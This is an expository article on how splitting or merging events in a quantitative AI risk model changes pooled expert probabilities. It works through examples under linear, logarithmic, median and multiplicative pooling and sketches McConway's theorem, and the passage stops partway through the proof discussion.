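# How splitting or merging events in an AI risk model changes pooled expert probabilities

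## What it means to pool probabilities and to split an event

An AI risk model is a structured estimate of how likely AI systems are to cause some harm. The modeller lists the events that lead to the harm, assigns each a probability and combines these into an overall estimate. In some older safety fields, many of the probabilities come from accident records. AI has few such records, so Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, ask experts to estimate the probabilities instead.

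Experts disagree, but the model usually needs one set of numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events that feed into it. The paper describes the aim of elicitation as a single probability distribution that represents the current state of expert opinion. An opinion pool is a formula for combining several experts' probabilities into one set of probabilities.

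The modeller therefore chooses the pooling rule and how finely to divide the harm into separate events, and neither choice depends on what the experts believe. Under the logarithmic pool, a widely used rule, dividing the harm more finely can change its total pooled probability even if no expert's beliefs change.

### Two experts who agree on the total

Suppose two experts each give a probability of 0.20 that AI causes a certain harm within some period, which leaves 0.80 for no harm. They disagree about how the harm would happen. Expert 1 puts 0.18 on misuse (people deliberately using an AI system to do damage) and 0.02 on loss of control (a system doing damage that its operators did not intend and cannot stop). Expert 2 puts 0.02 on misuse and 0.18 on loss of control. The example treats misuse and loss of control as mutually exclusive, but both could happen in the same period, and a real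 model would need a rule for that case.

A partition is a list of events of which exactly one will happen. "Harm, no harm" is a partition, and so is "misuse, loss of control, no harm". A modeller splits an event by replacing it with several events that make it up. Here, the modeller splits harm into two pathways, misuse and loss of control. Merging is the reverse. Statisticians also call these operations refining and coarsening.

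The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities. For n experts with probabilities P₁ to Pₙ, the pooled probability of an event A is

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A),

where the weights w₁ to wₙ are not negative and sum to one. A modeller can give a more competent expert a larger weight, or give everyone the same. Murray and colleagues in effect use this rule with equal weights: their simulation picks an expert at random for each run and takes every input from that person, so the results form an equal mixture of the experts' beliefs.

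The logarithmic pool, also called the geometric pool, takes two steps. It starts with the weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each event in the partition:

G(A) = P₁(A)^w₁ × P₂(A)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(A)^wₙ.

These means generally sum to less than one, so the rule then rescales them. If the partition consists of the events A₁ to Aₘ, the pooled probability of each is

P(Aⱼ) = G(Aⱼ) / [G(A₁) + G(A₂) + … + G(Aₘ)].

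Because the rule multiplies the experts' probabilities, an event's pooled probability is zero if any expert with positive weight gives it zero. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) therefore define the pool only for experts who give every possibility some positive probability. Otherwise, each possibility might get a zero from some expert, and the products would all be zero and could not be rescaled to sum to one.

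Now pool the two experts with equal weights. With two experts, the geometric mean is simply the square root of the product.

On the short list, both rules give a 0.20 probability of harm. The average of 0.20 and 0.20 is 0.20, and so is the square root of 0.20 × 0.20. Both rules also give a 0.80 probability of no harm, so the figures already sum to one.

On the long list, the linear pool gives misuse (0.18 + 0.02)/2 = 0.10 and loss of control the same. Together they make 0.20, as before. The logarithmic pool goes like this:

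- misuse: √(0.18 × 0.02) = √0.0036 = 0.06
- loss of control: √(0.02 × 0.18) = 0.06
- no harm: √(0.80 × 0.80) = 0.80
- sum: 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.80 = 0.92
- harm after rescaling: (0.06 + 0.06)/0.92 = 0.12/0.92 ≈ 0.13

| | Misuse | Loss of control | No harm | Harm, from the split list | Harm, from the unsplit list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 1 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Expert 2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
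| Linear pool | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The pooled probability of harm has dropped by about a third. Both experts said 0.20 throughout. (How far a split moves the figure in general depends on how differently the experts divide the event.)

"Geometric mean" can refer to more than one way of pooling probabilities. Forecasters sometimes combine estimates with the geometric mean of odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Both experts give odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, so the geometric mean is also 0.25, which converts back to a probability of 0.20. This is the logarithmic pool applied only to one event and its complement. Two analysts can therefore truthfully report that they "took the geometric mean" of the same experts, even though one gets 0.20 and the other gets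 0.13.

### The marginalization property

The linear pool passes a test in this example that the logarithmic pool fails. Statisticians call it the marginalization property. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, state it as a matter of order: it should make no difference whether one pools first and then adds up the parts of an event, or has each expert add up the parts first and then pools the totals. Write F for the pooling rule, H for the harm and H₁ to Hₖ for its pathways. The property requires that

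F(P₁, …, Pₙ)(H₁) + … + F(P₁, …, Pₙ)(Hₖ) = F(P₁(H), …, Pₙ(H)),

where Pᵢ(H) = Pᵢ(H₁) + … + Pᵢ(Hₖ) for each expert i. On the left, the rule works on the split list. On the right, it works on the list with only H and its complement.

The two sides are equal for the linear pool (0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20) but not for the logarithmic pool (0.13 and 0.20). Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) found the same contrast in a study of American steel flows, *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, so it isn't specific to AI. Under conditions that mathematicians have stated precisely, the linear pool is the only rule that has this property and leaves unanimous opinions unchanged.

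The failure starts before the rescaling. The geometric means of the two pathways sum to 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12, while the geometric mean of the two totals is 0.20. A sum of geometric means equals the geometric mean of the sums only when the experts divide the event in the same proportions. If both experts had put 0.18 on misuse and 0.02 on loss of control, the geometric means would have been 0.18 and 0.02, which sum to 0.20.

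Rescaling spreads the missing 0.08 over the whole list in proportion to each event's existing share. About 0.01 goes back to harm and about 0.07 goes to no harm, so no harm ends up at 0.87 even though both experts gave it exactly 0.80. The logarithmic pool preserves unanimity when experts give identical probabilities for every event on the list. These two experts agree on the total probability of harm but disagree on its parts, and the pool does not guarantee that the agreed total is preserved.

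Dietrich and List describe the rescaling as a "holistic element", meaning that the pooled figure for one event depends on what the experts think about the others. A linear pool's figure for an outcome depends only on the experts' figures for that outcome, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out. In an example from that work, one expert gives three outcomes 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool is 75%, 15% and 10%. If the second and third outcomes are merged before pooling, the experts' figures become 60% against 40% and 75% against 25%, and the logarithmic pool gives the first outcome 68%. Merging the other two outcomes lowers its pooled probability by seven percentage points, even though the first outcome itself has not been split or merged. The linear pool gives it 67.5% in both cases.

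The figure of 0.13 is arithmetically correct. Each pathway in the example has an expert who considers it very unlikely, and a low probability lowers a geometric mean more than an arithmetic mean. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* counts this as a strength of logarithmic pooling, because a low probability may reflect something that one expert knows and the other does not. The short list does not show that information. Arithmetic alone cannot settle whether the pooled total should respond to it.

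The property also assumes that each expert's own probabilities add up. Suppose Expert 1 gives 0.20 when asked about harm as a whole, but 0.20 for misuse and 0.05 for loss of control when asked about each separately. The parts then sum to 0.25. Averaging with Expert 2 gives 0.225 from the parts and 0.20 from the totals, so even the linear pool gives different results. The difference comes from Expert 1's inconsistent answers, not from the pooling rule.

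The list of events must also be a partition. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) considers experts who give probabilities for three exclusive propositions and also for "the first or the second", which overlaps with two of them. The same problem arises here if we list "harm" alongside its own two pathways. The geometric means are then 0.06 for each pathway, 0.20 for harm and 0.80 for no harm, which sum to 1.12. After rescaling, harm has a probability of 0.18 while its two pathways together have 0.11, and harm and no harm no longer sum to one. One remedy in the paper is to pool only over the finest partition and derive everything else by addition. This restores consistency, but in this example it gives harm a probability of 0.13, rather than the 0.20 we get by pooling harm and no harm directly.

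Finally, the weights must stay the same. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) states the property for linear pooling, which it calls "convex pooling", with a fixed set of weights. A modeller who finds an expert's breakdown odd and then gives that expert less weight will change the linear total if the experts' totals differ.

### Why modellers split events, and when the total matters

Despite the trouble, modellers split harm into narrower events mainly because a single total is little help to anyone trying to reduce it. Measures against misuse, such as screening users, may do nothing about a system that escapes its operators' control, and a developer cannot tell from a figure of 0.20 for "harm" which problem to work on. Murray and colleagues find that a more detailed model helps to rank mitigations because it shows which steps are critical. Splitting also makes test results easier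 to use, since benchmarks, the standardized tests that developers run on AI systems, usually measure abilities that are easier to link to one narrow step than to a whole catastrophe. And experts may find a narrow question easier to answer, because a broad one makes them weigh several factors at once.

Much of this splitting divides an event into successive steps, such as getting into a network and then deploying malicious code, where each step has a probability given that the earlier ones succeeded. The same models also split events into alternatives. Murray and colleagues use a "CHOICE" gate when taking one route rules out another. Their example is an attacker who can smuggle data out through disguised network traffic or through an insider with a USB stick, but cannot use both because of the risk of exposure. They use a different formula for routes that an attacker can try together, since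 the probabilities of overlapping routes do not simply add.

More detail has drawbacks. The same authors say that a breakdown into specific pathways will miss some possibilities that an expert's overall judgement might have covered, and that experts may picture different mechanisms when they answer narrow questions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, lists the right level of detail among the field's unresolved questions. Some participants doubted that extra complexity was worthwhile when data are so sparse. Two careful teams could therefore easily settle on different lists of pathways without either making a mistake.

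Part of the case for quantitative AI risk models is that their outputs can be compared with a risk threshold, a level of risk that a regulator or developer has decided not to exceed. A move in the total from 0.20 to 0.13 could therefore matter more than it would if the total were only a rough indication. Murray and colleagues point to aviation, where the American regulator requires failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. For AI, Jackson and colleagues discuss thresholds that could trigger a pause in deployment or a mandatory audit.

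Suppose the threshold in the two-expert example were 0.15. With the logarithmic pool, the system would fail on the short list and pass on the long one, so a developer could get a pass by asking for a more detailed model. With a linear pool, the system would fail on both. Dietrich and List give a related practical argument for rules that treat each event separately. Under such rules, whoever draws up the list cannot manipulate the collective probability of snow by adding hail to the list.

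## How far a split moves the pooled figure

In the two-expert example, the pooled probability dropped from 0.20 to 0.13 because the experts divided harm differently between misuse and loss of control. The affinity, a number from 0 to 1, measures how closely experts agree on such a division. Once we know it, we can calculate the drop exactly.

### The affinity formula

Consider what each expert believes about the pathways if harm does happen. Expert 1 puts 0.18 out of 0.20 on misuse, a share of 0.9, and the remaining share of 0.1 on loss of control. Expert 2's shares are 0.1 and 0.9. An expert's probability for a pathway Hⱼ is the expert's total for harm multiplied by that pathway's share:

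Pᵢ(Hⱼ) = Pᵢ(H) × Pᵢ(Hⱼ | H).

The geometric mean of a product equals the product of the geometric means, so the totals factor out. The geometric means of the pathways then add up to

G(H₁) + … + G(Hₖ) = G(H) × a(H),

where a(H) is the affinity within harm. To calculate it, take the weighted geometric mean of the experts' shares for each pathway and add the results:

a(H) = Σⱼ P₁(Hⱼ | H)^w₁ × P₂(Hⱼ | H)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(Hⱼ | H)^wₙ.

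The same calculation gives an affinity a(N) within "no harm". If no harm is a single entry on the list, every expert's share for it is 1, so a(N) is 1 too. The logarithmic pool then rescales, which divides harm and no harm by the same sum. That sum cancels when we take the odds, which leaves

pooled odds of harm after the split = pooled odds before the split × a(H) / a(N).

In the example, a(H) = √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The odds fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, which is a probability of 0.15/1.15 ≈ 0.13.

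Disagreement about the total does not affect the multiplier. Suppose Expert 1 gave harm a probability of 0.40 and Expert 2 gave it 0.05, with the same shares as before. On the unsplit list, the pooled odds would be 0.187, a probability of 0.16. The split would again multiply the odds by 0.6, to 0.112, a probability of 0.10.

Splitting an event also does not change the pooled ratio between any two of the other events. Roche (2019), in *Composite Bayesian inference*, describes a closely related property called invariance by hypothesis elimination. If we delete some events from the list and rescale each expert's remaining probabilities, the pooled ratios among the remaining events do not change. Someone who only wants to know whether misuse is more likely than loss of control can therefore ignore how finely the modeller divided "no harm".

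### Why splitting harm never raises the figure

When the weights sum to one, the affinity cannot exceed 1, by Hölder's inequality. De Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2015) use this inequality in *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions* to prove that rescaling works for any finite number of experts. *Pooling Probability Distributions and the Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) notes that, for two experts with equal weights, it reduces to the better-known Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

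The proof needs only the fact that a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the weighted arithmetic mean of the same numbers. For each pathway,

P₁(Hⱼ | H)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(Hⱼ | H)^wₙ ≤ w₁P₁(Hⱼ | H) + … + wₙPₙ(Hⱼ | H).

Summing both sides over all the pathways gives the affinity on the left and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1 on the right, because each expert's shares add up to 1. The two kinds of mean are equal only when the numbers being averaged are equal, so the affinity is 1 only if all experts with positive weight divide harm in the same proportions.

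If no expert changes any belief and the weights stay fixed, splitting "harm" can only lower its pooled probability or leave it unchanged. Splitting "no harm" can only raise the pooled probability of harm or leave it unchanged, because the affinity of "no harm" is in the denominator.

### How much disagreement it takes

Mild disagreement about the pathways barely changes the pooled probability. The table assumes two equally weighted experts who agree on the total probability of harm but divide it between the pathways in mirror-image proportions. The last two columns show the pooled probability of harm after the split for totals of 0.20 and 0.01.

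| Expert 1's division | Expert 2's division | Affinity | Total of 0.20 becomes | Total of 0.01 becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60:40 | 40:60 | 0.98 | 0.197 | 0.0098 |
| 70:30 | 30:70 | 0.92 | 0.186 | 0.0092 |
| 80:20 | 20:80 | 0.80 | 0.167 | 0.0080 |
| 90:10 | 10:90 | 0.60 | 0.130 | 0.0060 |
| 95:5 | 5:95 | 0.44 | 0.098 | 0.0044 |
| 99:1 | 1:99 | 0.20 | 0.047 | 0.0020 |

For a rare harm, the odds are almost the same as the probability, so the probability falls by nearly the same factor as the odds. The proportional drop is smaller for a likely harm. For example, an affinity of 0.6 multiplies the odds by 0.6, which lowers a probability of 0.90 only to 0.84.

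Neyman and Roughgarden's *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* gives an example in which a well-informed weather model puts the chance of an extreme event at 0.1% and a poorly informed one puts it at 20%. Linear pooling gives about 10%, so the poorly informed model largely determines the result. Logarithmic pooling gives about 1.6%, because a single low probability pulls the logarithmic pool down strongly. Splitting harm into separate events can create similar gaps between experts who agree on the total probability.

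The size of the change also depends on the experts' weights. If ten experts have equal weights and nine of them divide harm 90:10 while the tenth divides it 10:90, the affinity is 0.85. A shared total of 0.20 then becomes 0.17. Two experts with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give the same result. If one expert has all the weight, the affinity is 1 and the split doesn't change the pooled figure, which is simply that expert's probability.

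Some methods calculate the weights from the experts' own distributions. De Carvalho and colleagues tried three such methods on four experts' estimates of the probability that a piece of equipment would survive. Making the pooled distribution as uninformative as possible put all the weight on a single expert, while another method spread the weight almost evenly. If an analyst reruns a method like this after a split, the weights may change, and then the affinity formula no longer accounts for the whole difference.

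### Splitting again

Suppose the modeller now splits misuse into attacks by criminals and attacks by states, and splits loss of control in a similar way. Within each pathway, the two experts again disagree 90:10 against 10:90. Each pathway has an affinity of 0.6, so the affinity for harm as a whole falls to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The pooled odds of harm are 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09, which gives a probability of 0.083.

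In general, a second split multiplies each pathway's term in the affinity by the affinity within that pathway. None of these multipliers can exceed 1, so dividing harm more finely never undoes the effect of an earlier split. If the experts agree completely about the new sub-events, the pooled figure does not change.

For two experts, this follows from a general result in information theory. The Rényi divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. If the experts have weights w and 1 − w, the affinity equals e^(−(1 − w)D), where D is the Rényi divergence of order w between their shares. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) states that processing the data, which includes merging categories, never increases the divergence. Merging pathways therefore never lowers the affinity, and splitting them never raises it.

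How far the pooled figure can fall depends on what the new categories distinguish. Suppose the modeller splits harm by the size of the damage. Given that harm occurs, two experts' beliefs about the logarithm of the damage follow bell curves of the same width, with centres two standard deviations apart. A single cut halfway between the centres gives shares of 0.84 and 0.16 for one expert and the reverse for the other. The affinity between these shares is 0.73, so if both experts give harm a total probability of 0.20, the pooled figure falls to about 0.15.

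Narrower damage bands lower the affinity further, but only to a limit. *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) states that finite lists of categories can approximate the full divergence as closely as we like. No such list can exceed the full divergence, because merging categories never raises divergence. For these two bell curves, the formula van Erven and Harremoës give for normal distributions puts the limit of the affinity at e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61. The pooled probability of harm therefore approaches 0.13 as the bands narrow, but never falls below it.

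If each new split raises a new question on which the experts disagree just as strongly, the pooled probability of harm approaches zero as the splitting continues. After ten rounds of two-way splits with an affinity of 0.6 each time, the list has 1,024 pathways and the pooled probability is 0.0015, even though both experts still put the probability of harm at 0.20.

### Splitting "no harm"

Modellers have less reason to split "no harm", but they might do so to learn why harm fails to occur. They could separate a world where AI systems never become capable enough to cause harm from one where safeguards prevent it. Suppose Expert 1 puts 0.72 on the first and 0.08 on the second, and Expert 2 does the reverse. The geometric mean of the two experts' probabilities is √(0.72 × 0.08) = 0.24 for each outcome, so "no harm" now contributes 0.48 to the sum instead of 0.80.

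If harm is still a single entry, its pooled odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25/0.6 = 0.42, a probability of 0.29. If the modeller has already split harm into misuse and loss of control, the two affinities of 0.6 cancel out. Harm then contributes 0.12 and no harm 0.48, so the pooled probability is again 0.12/0.60 = 0.20. If the pooled figure stays the same after someone reworks the list, that is therefore weak evidence that the list doesn't matter, because two shifts may have cancelled.

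The same formula explains the three-outcome example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. One expert divides the second and third outcomes 90:10 and the other divides them 20:80, which gives an affinity of 0.71. When those two outcomes are merged, the pooled odds of the first outcome are 2.12. Dividing by 0.71 gives odds of 3, or a probability of 75%, which matches the pooled figure for the full list.

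### When an expert gives a pathway zero

Now suppose Expert 1 puts all 0.20 on misuse and none on loss of control, while Expert 2 does the reverse. Each pathway's geometric mean is √(0.20 × 0) = 0, so the affinity is also zero. The pooled probability of harm is therefore zero, although both experts put it at 0.20.

An analyst might replace each zero with a small number to meet Dietrich and List's condition that no probability be zero. The analyst would probably choose that number for convenience, but the choice can change the pooled probability of harm by a factor of about thirty. If each expert moves 0.001 onto the pathway they had ruled out, the pooled probability is 0.034. It is 0.011 if they move 0.0001, and 0.0011 if they move 0.000001.

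A single zero can also change the pooled figure a lot in a large panel. Suppose ten equally weighted experts each give harm a probability of 0.20. Nine of them put 0.18 on loss of control and 0.02 on misuse. The tenth puts all 0.20 on misuse and zero on loss of control. The pooled probability of loss of control is then zero, even though nine of the ten experts think it is the main danger. Pooled harm comes only from misuse and is about 0.03.

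Software can also hide the case where rescaling is impossible. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, consider a yes/no question on which one source gives a probability of 0 and the other gives 1. The formula then gives 0/0, so software that returns 1/2 is applying its own convention, not the pooling rule.

### Pooling the odds one event at a time

Analysts sometimes take the geometric mean of odds, which amounts to averaging the log odds, separately for each event on a list. Each calculation compares one event only with its own complement, so the pooled probabilities may not sum to one.

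In the basic example, the experts' odds for misuse are 0.18/0.82 = 0.220 and 0.02/0.98 = 0.020. Their geometric mean is 0.067, which corresponds to a probability of 0.063. The pooled probability is also 0.063 for loss of control and 0.80 for no harm, so the three sum to 0.925 instead of 1. The probability of harm therefore depends on how the analyst calculates it. It is 0.125 if the analyst adds the two pathways, 0.136 if the analyst first rescales all three probabilities to sum to 1, and 0.20 if the analyst subtracts the probability of no harm from 1.

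The affinity result shows that the separate figures can never sum to more than one. When we pool misuse alone, we use a list with two entries, "misuse" and "anything else". Moving to the full list splits only "anything else", which cannot lower the pooled probability of misuse. The same is true of every other event. Each event's separate figure is therefore no higher than its figure from the full logarithmic pool, and the figures from the full pool sum to one. It also follows that the separate figures for the pathways never add up to more than the figure for unsplit harm.

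### Medians and other averages

Analysts often prefer the median because a single extreme answer has little effect on it. With two experts, the median is the midpoint, the same as the equally weighted linear pool, so the split in the basic example does not change the pooled figure. With three experts, a split can move the median in either direction.

Suppose three experts give probabilities of (0.30, 0.02), (0.02, 0.30) and (0.02, 0.02) for harm from misuse and from loss of control. Their totals are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.04, so the median total is 0.32. If the model splits harm into the two pathways, the median for each is 0.02, and the medians add up to 0.04, an eighth of the median total.

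If the answers are instead (0.2, 0), (0.2, 0.2) and (0, 0.2), the median for each pathway is 0.2, and the two medians add up to 0.4. The experts' totals are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, with a median of 0.2, so this time splitting doubles the figure. Rescaling so that harm and no harm sum to one changes 0.04 to 0.056 and 0.4 to 0.33, which doesn't correct either figure.

When the experts all agree on the total and there are only two pathways, the medians add up to that total, because each expert's second answer is the total minus the first. With three pathways, the sum can be too low or too high. If three experts each put 0.18 on a different pathway and 0.01 on each of the other two, every expert's total is 0.20, but the medians add up to 0.03. If each expert instead puts 0.10 on two pathways and 0 on the third, and each rules out a different pathway, every total is still 0.20, but the medians add up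 to 0.30.

*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) describes Hölder pooling, a family that includes rules between the linear and logarithmic pools. Each rule raises the experts' probabilities to a chosen power, takes the weighted average, undoes the power and rescales. A power of 1 gives the linear pool, and the logarithmic pool is the limit as the power approaches zero. On the split list in the basic example, the pooled probability of harm is 0.17 with a power of 1/2 and 0.083 with a power of −1 (the harmonic mean). A power of 2 gives 0.24, which is higher than either expert's total. All of these rules give 0.20 on the unsplit list.

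### Weights that sum to more than one

So far, a split has not changed the logarithmic pool's figure when the experts divide harm in the same way. Even then, it can change the figure if the weights sum to more than one.

Multiplicative pooling multiplies the experts' probabilities together and rescales the products to sum to 1, which amounts to giving each expert a weight of 1. Suppose two experts both give misuse 0.1, loss of control 0.1 and no harm 0.8. With misuse and loss of control listed separately, the products are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.64, so pooled harm is 0.02/0.66 = 0.030. If the two are merged into a single harm event, each expert gives it 0.2, the products are 0.04 and 0.64, and pooled harm is 0.04/0.68 = 0.059. The split roughly halves the pooled probability of harm even though the experts agree on every probability.

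If the weights sum to W and all the experts divide harm equally among k pathways, the split multiplies the pooled odds by k^(1 − W). With two experts at weight 1, the multiplier is 1/k, so ten equal pathways would cut the odds to a tenth. Disagreement about how to divide the harm lowers the odds further. If W is less than one, the split raises the pooled odds when the experts agree.

Larger weights make sense when several experts have independent evidence for the same conclusion. The group then has more evidence than any one member, so the pooled probability should be more extreme than a simple average. Roche notes that weights summing to one implicitly treat the sources as fully redundant and tend to produce cautious probabilities, while a weight of 1 for each source treats them as independent and may make the result overconfident. Forecasters also "extremize" by multiplying the average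 log-odds by a number greater than one. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which this improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

Splitting cannot change the result of extremizing a single yes/no total, because the calculation doesn't use a list of pathways. But it can when an analyst applies the same adjustment to a whole list, because the weights then in effect sum to more than one. In the basic example, multiplying by 1.5 gives a pooled probability of harm of 0.11 on the unsplit list and 0.04 on the split one. Splitting has a smaller effect under a milder adjustment. Tammet and colleagues simulated two sources that shared part of their evidence and found that the best equal weights were 0.6 each. With those weights, splitting would lower the pooled figure for the two unanimous experts from 0.159 to 0.142.

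Splitting an event shifts the pooled figure even when the experts are unanimous, because it changes the prior implied by plain multiplication. Koliander and colleagues give a version of multiplicative pooling that corrects for the experts' shared prior, meaning the probabilities they held before seeing their separate evidence, which would otherwise be counted again with each expert's answer. Plain multiplication gives the same result as this corrected rule with equal prior probabilities for everything on the list. The implied prior for harm is therefore 1/2 on the unsplit list and 2/3 on the split list, where harm covers two of the three events and each has a prior of 1/3. An answer of 0.20 is further below 2/3 than 1/2, so it counts as stronger evidence against harm on the split list.

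Stating the prior explicitly removes this part of the problem. Suppose the shared prior is 0.05 for misuse, 0.05 for loss of control and 0.90 for no harm. The corrected rule for two experts multiplies their probabilities for each event, divides by the prior and rescales the results to sum to 1. If both experts assign 0.1 to misuse, 0.1 to loss of control and 0.8 to no harm, pooled harm is 0.36 on both the split and merged lists, because the experts divide harm between misuse and loss of control in the same proportions as the prior.

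Splitting harm into pathways can still move the corrected rule's pooled figure, in either direction, when the experts divide harm between the pathways in different proportions from the prior. For the two experts in the basic example, who favour opposite pathways, splitting lowers pooled harm from 0.36 to 0.17. If both experts instead put 0.18 on misuse and 0.02 on loss of control, splitting raises pooled harm from 0.36 to 0.48. On the split list, the rule treats their answers as two independent pieces of evidence for the same pathway, an agreement that isn't visible on the unsplit list.

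Koliander and colleagues show that the corrected rule is right when the experts' observations are independent given the true outcome. Whether that condition holds can depend on the list of events. For example, observations that are independent given misuse and independent given loss of control may still be dependent given only that some harm occurred.

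## Why linear pooling is unaffected, and under what conditions

Every nonlinear rule in the previous section gives a probability of harm that some split can change. The linear pool escapes because it only multiplies by constants and adds. Averaging the experts' totals and adding up the averages for the pathways are the same sum in a different order:

w₁[P₁(H₁) + P₁(H₂)] + w₂[P₂(H₁) + P₂(H₂)] = [w₁P₁(H₁) + w₂P₂(H₁)] + [w₁P₁(H₂) + w₂P₂(H₂)].

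Proving that no other reasonable rule has this property is harder, but McConway did so in 1981. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) calls his paper the classic axiomatization of linear pooling, meaning that it derives the rule from a few requirements.

### McConway's theorem

The theorem is about a rule that an analyst fixes before seeing any answers. It has four conditions:

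1. The rule accepts any probability distributions the experts might give, and always returns a probability distribution.
2. The rule has the marginalization property for every way of merging events on the list.
3. The rule has zero preservation: if every expert gives an event probability zero, its pooled probability is zero.
4. The list has at least three possible outcomes.

Any rule that meets these conditions is a linear pool. Its weights are non-negative, sum to one and stay the same for every event and every set of answers.

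Zero preservation applies only when all the experts give an event zero probability, whereas under the logarithmic pool one expert's zero is enough to make the pooled probability zero. Koliander and colleagues show that unanimity can replace zero preservation. Unanimity means that if all the experts give the same distribution, the pool must return it. The logarithmic pool satisfies unanimity, so the condition it fails is marginalization.

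### The proof

If we merge all events other than E (say, misuse) into one, the list has two entries, E and "not E". Pᵢ(E) fully describes expert i's opinion on this list, because the probability of "not E" is 1 − Pᵢ(E). The pooled probability of E can therefore depend only on the experts' probabilities for E, so we can write it as f_E(P₁(E), …, Pₙ(E)).

The marginalization property requires E to have the same pooled probability on the long list as on the short one. E's pooled probability on the long list therefore cannot depend on how the experts divide their remaining probability among the other outcomes. The logarithmic pool does not meet this requirement, since merging two outcomes in the three-outcome example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* changed the pooled probability of the third.

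So far, the function could differ from event to event. A rule might, for instance, treat misuse differently from loss of control. Zero preservation excludes this. Take three outcomes A, B and C, and suppose each expert i gives xᵢ to A, nothing to B and 1 − xᵢ to C. Write x for the whole set of numbers x₁ to xₙ. Each expert also gives xᵢ to the event "A or B", whose pooled probability is the sum of the pooled probabilities of A and B. Since B gets zero,

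f_(A or B)(x) = f_A(x) + 0.

Now suppose each expert i assigns probability xᵢ to B and 0 to A. The same reasoning gives f_(A or B)(x) = f_B(x), so f_A and f_B are the same function. The argument works for any two outcomes and for any larger event, as long as at least one outcome is left to receive the remaining probability, so we can drop the subscript and write f.

Next, let each expert give xᵢ to A, yᵢ to B and the rest to C. The pooled probability of "A or B" is f(x + y), and it must equal the sum of the pooled probabilities of A and B:

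f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

This equation leaves room only for a weighted average. In the basic example, the experts give misuse 0.18 and 0.02, and the equation lets us separate their contributions:

f(0.18, 0.02) = f(0.18, 0) + f(0, 0.02).

Let w₁ be f(1, 0), the pooled probability of an event that Expert 1 considers certain and Expert 2 considers impossible. If we split this event into two parts that Expert 1 considers equally likely, their pooled probabilities must add up to w₁, so f(0.5, 0) is half of w₁. In the same way, f(0.01, 0) is a hundredth of w₁, f(0.18, 0) is 0.18w₁, and f(t, 0) = w₁t for every fraction t between 0 and 1. The same formula holds when t is irrational. f(t, 0) never falls as t rises, because the amount added is itself a pooled probability and cannot be negative. So f(t, 0) lies between its values at fractions just below and just above t, and must equal w₁t.

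Expert 2's contribution works the same way, so f(0.18, 0.02) = 0.18w₁ + 0.02w₂. Neither weight can be negative, since each is a pooled probability. If both experts are certain of an event, they both assign zero to everything else. The pooled probability of everything else is then zero and that of the event is 1, so w₁ + w₂ = f(1, 1) = 1. The same argument works for more than two experts.

### Parallel results

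Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, credit the classic result to Aczél and Wagner (1980) as well as McConway. They credit McConway, and also Wagner's *Allocation, Lehrer models, and the consensus of probabilities* (1982), with showing that a rule using the same function for every event must be linear. McConway's paper was still forthcoming when Wagner cited it.

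In *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, Lehrer and Wagner (1983) state a version of the result that doesn't involve merging. For a fixed list of at least three exclusive outcomes, they require the pooled probability of each outcome to depend only on the experts' probabilities for that outcome. Together with zero preservation, this requirement forces the pool to be a weighted average. Under these conditions, an analyst who wants to pool each row of a spreadsheet separately and have the results sum to one must use the linear pool, even if they never intend to split or merge events.

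Koliander and colleagues extend the theorem to continuous quantities, such as the amount of damage, where each expert gives a probability density. The earlier proofs did not settle this case because they also required the pooling rule to handle an expert who puts all the probability on a single exact value. The two-outcome exception does not arise, since a continuous range can always be divided into more than two parts.

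### Why two outcomes are not enough

On a list with only "harm" and "no harm", the marginalization property imposes almost no constraint, because the only possible merger produces an event that is certain to happen. There is also no third outcome to which the leftover probability can be assigned, so the second and third steps of the proof do not apply.

All that remains is that the pooled probabilities of harm and no harm sum to one. If the rule treats both events alike, this means

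f(x) + f(1 − x) = 1,

where 1 − x stands for the experts' probabilities of no harm. The geometric mean of odds satisfies this equation, because swapping harm and no harm turns the odds upside down. Suppose two experts give harm 0.40 and 0.05. The pooled probability is 0.16. If we pool their probabilities of no harm instead, 0.60 and 0.95, we get 0.84.

Lehrer and Wagner note that a wide variety of nonlinear rules also pass this test when there are only two outcomes. With three experts, the median passes because the middle answers for harm and no harm always sum to one. An extremized average of log-odds also passes.

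A third outcome adds one term to the equation. For any three sets of answers that sum to one for every expert,

f(x) + f(y) + f(z) = 1.

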